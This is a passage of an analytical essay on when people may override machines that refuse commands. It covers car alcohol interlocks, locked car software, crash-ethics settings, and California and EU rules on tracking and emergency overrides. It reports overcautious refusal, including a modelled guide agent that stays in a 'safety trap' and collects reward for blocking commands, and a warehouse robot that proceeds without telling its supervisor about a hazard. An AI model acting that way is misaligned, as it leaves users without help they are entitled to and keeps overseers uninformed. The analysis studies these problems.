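Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example closer to a household robot. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors find that a bracket has partly collapsed. The supervisor cannot see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, and values a safe retrieval at 430 and an accident at −840, so the plan looks slightly worthwhile to her:

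0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Since asking takes time and seems pointless, the robot does not ask, and the stack falls into the aisle. If she knew that it asked only after finding a hazard, she would stop it when it asked. With these values, she should stop the robot whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds 34 percent, so its warnings would be worth acting on even if almost two in three were wrong.

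The same reasoning applies to a car that will not start. The message "unable to start" alone gives sober and drunk drivers the same information. If the car displayed the alcohol reading, a driver who had drunk nothing would know the reading was wrong. Someone who felt fine the morning after a party might learn that they were still over the limit and decide not to drive. An explanation can therefore raise q and lower r, which makes the override safer without restricting it.

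Researchers have worked for years on robots that explain their refusals. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) traces the idea to Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who showed how a robot could assess a command and give its reason for rejecting it. Their robot checked whether it knew how to do the task, whether it was physically able to, whether it could do it now, whether its role obliged it to, and whether the action was permissible. A user can respond differently to each reason, for example by charging a flat battery instead of arguing with the robot.

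An explanation will not help much if the device is not rewarded for getting the user to their destination. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, modelled a guide dog that may refuse its handler's commands. The guide gains a point for blocking a harmful command and loses one for blocking a harmless command, but earns nothing when the handler arrives. It can therefore remain indefinitely in what they call a safety trap, a situation from which no safe command leads to the destination, and collect a point for every harmful command it blocks. When a safe route exists, the handler can insist on it and will eventually arrive, but the model assumes that the surroundings never change and that the guide never makes mistakes.

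Manufacturers can face a similar incentive. A company that pays for the crashes its cars cause but not for the trips they wrongly refuse will tend to set its sensors too strictly. Regulators could correct this by making companies report false refusals and compensate the drivers.

### Who bears the harm

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that the right to override a machine should depend on why it refused. They would also require the person overriding it to have the authority to do so and to accept liability for the result.

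| Why the machine refuses | May the user override it? | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the user | Yes | The user may be a child, or too drunk to judge |
| Danger to people nearby | No | Almost every car journey puts others at some risk |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency | A robotaxi passenger has a weaker claim than a private owner |
| The act is illegal or unethical | Yes | Many laws exist to protect other people |
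| The machine has something more urgent to do | In an emergency | It may be helping someone else |

Slavkovik and colleagues defend the ban on endangering people nearby by pointing out that bystanders cannot consent to the risk. This is a good reason to treat bystanders differently, but a complete ban goes too far, because the size of the risk should count as well as who bears it. They also describe a passenger forcing a robotaxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. Such a turn carries some danger to others even on an empty street, but it should be out of the question only when the street is full of people.

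Accepting liability is a weak condition for an override when the harm could be fatal. It gives a careful person a reason to reconsider and helps a victim's family get compensation, but a driver who expects the trip to go well has little reason to worry about liability.

Drunk driving endangers both the driver and other people. According to NHTSA, 61 percent of the people who died in drunk-driving crashes in 2024 were the impaired drivers themselves. Another 12 percent were their passengers, 16 percent were in other vehicles, and 11 percent were pedestrians, cyclists or others outside any vehicle.

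Someone who thinks the law should never protect adults from themselves would count only the harm to people outside the impaired driver's vehicle. This lowers H from $1,380 to about $370, and the break-even cost of a false refusal from $600 to about $160, which is still more than a taxi costs. So with a 99.9 percent accurate sensor, the argument against an unrestricted override does not depend on protecting drivers from their own choices.

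Passengers are harder to classify, because an adult who gets into a car with a drunk friend has made some kind of choice but a child has not. Of the 221 children aged 14 and under who died in these crashes, 117 were riding with the impaired driver. Including passengers brings the break-even cost to about $235.

The driver's consent is doubtful too, because alcohol affects the judgement needed to give it. Letting owners decide in advance, while sober, whether they can override the car when drunk could better respect their wishes, at least for the part of the risk that is theirs to take.

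### Doctorow and Gans on locked cars

If owners can rewrite the software, a limit that protects other people may not last. Cory Doctorow, a writer and campaigner against digital locks, made this point in a Guardian column, *The problem with self-driving cars* (2015). He used a familiar puzzle in which a self-driving car can either save its driver or sacrifice the driver to save a busload of children. Doctorow thought the choice itself was a shallow question, and asked how anyone would stop the driver from reprogramming a car built to make the sacrifice.

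The obvious way to stop owners from changing a car's software is to let the car run only software signed by the manufacturer or a ministry, and to make it a crime to teach people how to bypass the check. Doctorow admitted that the argument for this was strong. He compared amateur changes to the software to performing brain surgery on yourself, since the software controls a fast, heavy object surrounded by people.

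His first objection was that people eventually get past the lock on every popular device, and that a ban mainly stops them from getting help from a legitimate business. Until Britain's telecoms regulator clarified in 2002 that unlocking a mobile phone was legal, people used downloaded software or went to an illegal trader. Afterwards they could go to a newsagent. He concluded that self-driving cars will never be safe if their safety depends on nobody being able to alter them.

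He also argued that locks would be harmful even if they worked. A lock has to hide some files and programs from the owner, who could otherwise delete them, and criminals can use the same hiding place. Sony BMG secretly installed anti-copying software on hundreds of thousands of computers. The software made certain files invisible, and other people then used it to hide malicious programs. A hijacked car is more dangerous than a hijacked computer. In 2015 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers showed that they could take control of a Jeep remotely. If police could order any car to pull over, a kidnapper who imitated the police signal could do so too.

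The economist Joshua Gans replied in Digitopoly's *Who should control your car's software* that Doctorow had left out externalities, since owners who reprogram their cars to protect themselves may put everyone else in more danger. If society has decided that cars should save as many lives as possible, it has to stop individuals from opting out. Gans saw less reason to stop owners from making changes that could harm only themselves. The company could allow those changes but refuse to pay for any damage, much as a phone maker can withdraw the warranty.

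Gans also argued that letting owners alter self-driving cars would make the cars harder to coordinate. They will work best if each can predict what the others will do, and a car that meets an altered one cannot tell whether it is altered or broken. Owners could be allowed to make changes if their cars announced them, but someone with a bad motive could remove the announcement. Gans conceded that if locks cannot work, as Doctorow argued, it would be better to leave owners in control, as they are of ordinary cars, and to expect smaller safety gains from automation.

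Doctorow's first objection proves less than he claimed, because a lock can be useful without stopping everyone. The 1974 seat-belt interlock raised belt use even though people had disabled it in about a third of cars. If 2 percent of owners altered their self-driving cars, the other 98 percent would still follow the rule.

His security objection is stronger, because a flaw in a locked car can affect every car of that model at once, and the people inside may have no way to take over. The security expert Bruce Schneier partly agreed with both arguments. In *Cory Doctorow on Software Security and the Internet of Things* (2015), he wrote that society will want devices to prevent their owners from making certain changes, but that the known method does not work and creates new weaknesses.

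Secrecy is easier to avoid than Doctorow suggested. Anti-copying software must hide a secret from the computer's owner, but a signature check does not, because the key stored in the car is public. A manufacturer could let owners and independent researchers read all the driving software and its records while still controlling which version runs on public roads. Owners and researchers could then find faults and abuses without being able to make the car more dangerous to others. Companies would object that rivals could copy their work, and attackers would find some faults too. Regulators could address the concern about copying by limiting full access to accredited researchers under a duty of confidence.

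Gans's argument also has limits. Externalities can justify a lock on braking software, but not one on a heated seat or a battery's spare capacity. They also don't establish that the manufacturer should choose the rule. Gans himself called the assumption that restrictions will be sensible "a big 'if'". Some overrides help other people, such as when a driver moves out of the way of a fire engine that the software has misidentified.

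Together, the two arguments support a lock that an outside body has approved to guard against a stated danger to others, with the software open to inspection. They also support a way to stop the car without relying on the driving software, because passengers would need that protection if somebody hijacked it.

### Should owners choose how their car crashes?

An article in Fortune (2015) described a version of the puzzle that annoyed Doctorow, in which a child runs out in front of a car with a cat on one side and a cliff on the other. A human driver reacts in an instant, but an engineer has to decide in advance what the car will do. This raises the question of whether the owner should be able to change that decision.

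Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that car owners should have an "ethical knob". At one end, the car would favour the people inside it, at the other it would favour everyone else, and in the middle it would treat all lives equally. The person who set the knob would be morally and perhaps legally responsible for the choice, and an insurer could charge more for a selfish setting. The law often excuses people who save themselves by harming a stranger in a sudden emergency, but it is much less clear that it would excuse a company that programmed a whole fleet to protect passengers in the same way.

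In the same year, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a mandatory setting that would minimize everyone's risk. They thought that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that in every such crash, either the one person in the car or two people outside it must die. Each car has the same small chance, d, of facing this choice in a year, and everyone is equally likely to be one of the people outside. Your yearly risk of dying this way is then:

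| | Other cars minimize deaths | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimizes deaths | d | 3d |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 2d |

Choosing the selfish setting cuts a person's risk by an amount d, whatever others choose. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 2d, whereas a mandatory unselfish setting would reduce it to d.

Surveys suggest that people would behave much as Gogoll and Müller feared. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys of almost 2,000 Americans. Most thought that a car should sacrifice its passenger if this saved enough pedestrians, and they wanted other people to buy such cars, but they preferred a car for themselves that protected its passengers. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 without a government requirement that it minimize deaths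 and 21 with one.

This last result is the best argument against a mandatory setting. The United States had 39,254 road deaths in 2024. If self-driving cars halved that number, each percentage point of driving that stayed with human drivers would mean about 196 more deaths a year. A perfect rule for the crashes in the puzzle would probably save fewer people than that, because those crashes are so rare. But the surveys asked people to imagine a car sacrificing them, sometimes along with a family member, which makes the risk seem far larger than it is, and buyers in a showroom might never think about it.

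A car that can detect a dilemma early enough to choose whom to hit can usually brake early enough to avoid it, so its everyday settings will matter more than its rules for such dilemmas. On every journey, the room it leaves when passing a cyclist and its speed past a row of parked vans shift a little risk between the occupants and other people. An owner who chose "assertive" settings to save two minutes would add to other people's risk hundreds of times a year.

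The law should therefore set a minimum level of protection for people outside the car and let owners choose only settings that protect those people at least that well. An adult travelling alone could set Contissa's knob to favour strangers' safety over their own, but a parent with children on board should not be able to. Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars already forbids any system to weigh lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone.

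### Giving the person a clear role

Lawmakers who distrust both the machine and its owner may want a person to review the machine's decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that this can make a system worse. They say regulators often add people "sloppily", in ways that set up both the person and the system to fail. The three law professors disagree with one another about how far to trust people or algorithms, and they take no side on which should decide.

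"Humans in the Loop" describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to supply an ability the algorithm lacks and overlook the new problems that the combination creates. Uber's safety driver in Arizona could recognize a pedestrian, but she lost concentration because the job gave her nothing to do for hours.

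Crootof and colleagues propose first deciding what the person is for. A person may be there to correct errors, keep the system going when it breaks down, explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility, slow the process down, or merely be a "warm body". These jobs need different powers and can conflict. For example, someone whose job is to slow things down will be a poor choice for emergencies. Crootof and colleagues point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have set rules for the whole system, including the design of the controls and the operators' working conditions.

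Suppose a car refuses to start because its sensor detects alcohol, then connects the driver to a worker who can override the sensor. A worker who hears only the driver's voice and has ten seconds to decide will probably override the sensor for nearly everyone, which makes it useless, or for nearly no one, which makes the telephone line useless. A worker whose job is to correct the sensor's mistakes needs to see the reading and be able to order a second test. A worker whose job is to judge emergencies needs to know where the nearest ambulance is and have permission to let someone drive who really has been drinking.

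## Who may use an override, and how is abuse prevented?

The worker on that telephone line also has to decide whether the caller has any right to use the car. Ownership is often the wrong test, because the person in danger may be a passenger, a patient, a child in the back seat or a tenant whose landlord installed the heating. The registered owner may be asleep in another town or the person the driver is running from.

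### When the danger comes from the account holder

Many new cars come with a phone app that shows where the car is and sends it commands. The findings in the California Legislature's *SB-1394 Access to connected vehicle service* (2024) describe abusive partners using these apps to follow people, lock the doors, turn on the ignition, stop an electric car from charging, and record video and sound. The victim may not know that the car is connected to an app.

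In 2023 Reuters reported that a woman with a restraining order against her husband had asked Tesla to end his access to her car. Tesla said it could not while he was a co-owner, and she lost the lawsuit that followed. Davis Vanguard (2026) reports that, according to the Consumer Federation of California, a campaign group, manufacturers have refused to protect survivors in other cases.

California's 2024 law lets a driver ask the manufacturer to cut off someone else's access. The driver must send the car's identification number and proof of legal possession, such as a title, a divorce decree or a restraining order that awards the car to the driver. A court order giving one person sole use outranks joint title, which was the obstacle in the Tesla case. The manufacturer must end the access within two business days, without charging a fee or asking for the account holder's approval. An abusive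 co-owner keeps their legal share in the car but loses, in Honoré's terms, part of the right to manage it.

While considering the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) objected that two business days is a long time for someone who is leaving that night. A request sent on a Friday may not take effect until Tuesday, and the two days begin only when the request is complete. A survivor whose name isn't on the title must get a court order first.

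The law's better protection is a control inside the car that immediately stops anyone outside from seeing its location through the app. It must be prominent and work without an app or a password. Only a driver inside the car can turn tracking back on, and the account holder gets no alert. The driver does not have to prove anything, so the control would help a survivor who has no papers. An account holder who opens the app may still notice the car is missing from the map, but by then the driver could be many miles away.

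### The July 2026 deadline

Manufacturers had until 1 July 2026 to add the control to existing cars that could receive it through a software update. On 23 June their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned in *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk Without Immediate Action* (2026) that sales of new and used cars in California might stop. It said that development of a model begins seven to eight years before it reaches the road, that changes to connected services must not interfere with navigation, theft prevention or emergency calls, and that some existing cars could not get the control through software alone.

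The objection is reasonable for cars that manufacturers had already designed but not yet sold. It is weaker for older cars, because the 2024 law covered only those that could be equipped through a software update. The association, which said it feared lawsuits, would reply that a court might disagree with a manufacturer about which older cars qualified.

Senator Cabaldon, who also wrote the bill on keeping manual driving, replaced the contents of an unrelated bill, SB 719, with new deadlines. On 29 June the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB719*, and Governor Newsom signed it the next day. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) changes more than the dates:

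| | 2024 law | Law since 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control in existing cars | By 1 July 2026, if a software update can add it | By 1 July 2027 for 2027 and older models, unless "technologically infeasible" |
| Control in new cars | In cars made from January 2028 | In all 2031 models, and in 2028–2030 models as soon as practicable after sale, unless infeasible |
| Signal to people in the car | Shows when someone outside has accessed the car's location or other remote services, from 2028 | Shows whether location access is switched on, from 2031 models |
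| Vehicles covered | All with connected services, except rental cars | Only those with a maximum loaded weight under 6,001 pounds, except rental cars |

The manufacturers called this one additional year, while the Consumer Federation of California called it a five-year delay. Each is right about some cars. The infeasibility exception matters more than either date, because the text doesn't specify who decides whether it applies. The federation objected that manufacturers would decide for themselves. The columnist Dan Walters concluded in CalMatters' *Tech devices in California's new cars create thorny political issues* (2026) that nobody can say for certain when, "if ever", cars will have the control.

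The weight limit attracted less attention. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) described it as a way to exempt commercial vehicles, but most full-size pickups and many family SUVs also exceed it. Because the new definition of "vehicle" applies to the whole chapter, it appears to remove these vehicles from the two-day request process. The manufacturers' association, however, said the bill made no substantive change to that process. If the definition does remove them, survivors who drive large SUVs lost the right to use the process on 30 June. An exemption for business-owned vehicles would have avoided this.

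Legislators could reasonably have given manufacturers more time, but they should also have required each one to show a regulator why a particular model could not have the control.

### Overrides for police and fire crews

California has been quicker to give emergency services authority over self-driving cars. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually demanded that Waymo's chief executive take the cars off the streets, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

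A 2024 law had already set out the remedy, which took effect in July 2026. Companies must have a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Each driverless car must have a voice device that lets an official standing beside it reach a remote worker, also within 30 seconds. That worker must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

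Thirty-one calls in a day is not many, so a dedicated line should be able to handle the calls from another power cut. Moving hundreds of stranded cars at once will be harder, and the 30-second limit applies only to answering the call.

Officials can also order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area, for example around a fire. The company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, though the cars may take longer to get out. An earlier draft from the California DMV (2026) would have kept an area closed until the agency that closed it authorized travel again. Under the final rule, the official sets a duration and can extend it. This is better because a busy fire department could easily forget to cancel an order after the fire is out.

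The California DMV's rules don't require manufacturers to fit a manual override, though the DMV lists access to "manual vehicle override systems" among the rules' highlights. If a car has an override, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilize or move the car, and the manufacturer must train them.

Police and firefighters have a claim to override power that passengers mostly lack. A stalled robotaxi can delay an ambulance, so having no override can harm people outside the car. An official at the scene can also see things the software may misread, such as a fire hose across the road. There are far fewer officials than passengers, their employers can train them, and they can lose their jobs for misusing the power. Passengers who grab the controls of a moving car may cause more crashes than they prevent.

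These reasons support moving a car out of the way, but not letting an officer use the voice link to hold a passenger who has done nothing wrong. Companies should therefore record every such order and who gave it.

They also do not justify leaving passengers to wait. The California DMV's testing rules set no time limit for remote staff to answer passengers who use the car's two-way link. Someone whose robotaxi has stopped beside a wildfire needs an answer as quickly as a fire crew does.

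### Who the European rules empower

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The measures must suit the risk and the context, so they can differ between products.

This power usually goes to employees. The Act requires deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis published by In Principle, points out that the Act never plainly orders deployers to carry out the oversight, but argues that they must, because the Act would otherwise defeat its own purpose. That reading seems right, but a company that wanted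 to save money on staff could dispute it in court.

Someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. A hospital that uses an AI system to set insulin doses would have to choose a trained person who could overrule it, but a patient using the same system at home would have only the controls the manufacturer had built in. Article 14 gives the patient no personal right to an override, and a manufacturer might comply by giving most of the control to the clinic.

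Article 14 covers few of the devices in an ordinary home. It applies to AI on a list of sensitive uses, and to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must already pass an outside safety assessment. Many medical devices qualify, and some toys may, but an ordinary thermostat or shopping agent generally doesn't. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, although the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Credit scoring is on the list, so software that decides who gets a car loan is generally high-risk. Software that decides when to disable the borrower's car probably isn't, even though its mistakes can leave someone stranded at night.

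The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The deal leaves AI in machinery mainly to a separate law, the Machinery Regulation.

That regulation applies from January 2027 and is closer to what a bystander needs. Most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly, and anyone nearby can press it, whoever owns the machine. People must also be able to correct a self-learning machine at any time to keep it safe. But the regulation excludes cars and most electrical household appliances, which have their own safety laws. It covers a robot lawnmower but not a robot vacuum cleaner, and whether it covers a general-purpose household robot is less clear.

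### Keeping an override out of the wrong hands

Thieves, stalkers and attackers may want the same override as the person it is meant for. A control that hides a survivor's car from her husband could also hide a stolen car from its owner. California's law largely avoids this problem, because the manufacturer can still see the car's location when the control hides it from other people. After a theft, police can get a warrant and ask the company where the car is.

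The usual safeguards all cost honest users something, and each has its own way of failing:

| Safeguard | Cost to an honest user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user must be physically present | No help from a distance | The dangerous person may also have a key |
| Authentication, such as a code or fingerprint | Delay, and sometimes a lockout | A thief steals the code, or someone forces the user to give it up |
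| A time limit | The override may end too soon | A person can do serious harm within the limit |
| A tamper-evident log | Some loss of privacy | It may not show who pressed the button, and nobody may read it in time |
| Later justification | Worry and paperwork | It doesn't deter people who expect not to be found |

Requiring physical presence is the best safeguard against distant attackers. Someone who breaks into a company's servers might send a false command to every car in a fleet, but if the override requires pressing a button inside the car, they can affect only one car at a time. This requirement does little against someone in the same household. A husband who still lives with the driver can get into the car at night and turn tracking back on, so the driver needs to check the setting before each trip.

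Authentication can keep out a thief, but it also stops people who are injured, panicking or borrowing the car. Suppose that people try to use an override 1,000 times, 990 of them for a good reason. A code stops nine of the ten improper attempts but also 5 percent of the proper ones, or about 50. The code is worth having only if an improper override does more than

50 ÷ 9 ≈ 5.6

times as much harm as wrongly blocking a proper one. A door release clearly fails this test, since opening the door of a parked car from inside harms almost nobody. A remote command for extra insulin passes it easily. A false command could kill the patient, and a patient who forgets the code can still use the buttons on the pump.

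The user can sometimes complete the check before the emergency. A California agency that wants to issue orders to clear an area first notifies the manufacturer, which then has 30 business days to supply what the agency needs. The two can use that time to agree on how to recognize a genuine order. Otherwise, the company would have two minutes to work out whether a message came from the fire department or from someone else who wanted robotaxis off a street.

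A weak check can be enough if it distinguishes legitimate users from thieves. California lets manufacturers ask for a mobile number linked to the car's account before the tracking stops, but bars them from sending a code to that phone. Most thieves will not know the number, while a spouse usually will. The check would fail a survivor whose partner had registered the car with a phone she didn't know about.

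Time limits suit overrides that endanger other people, such as Virginia's half-minute allowance for speeding, but not the control that turns off location tracking. If tracking came back on each time the car started, as speed assistance does in Europe, an abuse survivor who once forgot to turn it off could reveal where she was living.

Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. The device can also periodically send its latest code to an outside body, so that nobody can replace the whole log unnoticed. That body needs only the code, so the record of where the car went can stay in the car. A related rule in the EU Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in safety-critical software.

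A log can endanger a driver if the wrong person can read it. California therefore bars a manufacturer that has cut off someone's access from giving that person any data about the car from after the cut-off. The rule should also cover override records, since a list of when and where a driver turned off the tracking would be nearly as useful to a stalker as the tracking itself.

Letting people justify an override afterwards works best when the authorities can identify them and they have something to lose, as with a police officer or a licensed driver who speeds to hospital. They can act at once, and an investigator can then compare their account with the log. The review has to be lenient towards honest mistakes, or people will hesitate when they should act. Some overrides should need no justification, such as when a patient refuses further shocks from a defibrillator or a driver stops her car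 from broadcasting its location.

The same approach would improve California's request process while drivers wait for the in-car control. Manufacturers can end an app user's access in minutes by changing the account, without redesigning the car. They could cut off access as soon as a request arrived, check the papers over the next two business days and restore access if the claim was false. The person making the request would still have to show some link to the car, so that a stranger who had copied its identification number through the windscreen could not lock out its owner. A false claim would usually leave someone unable to see or control their car from a phone for a few days, while a delay could let a violent partner follow the driver to a refuge.
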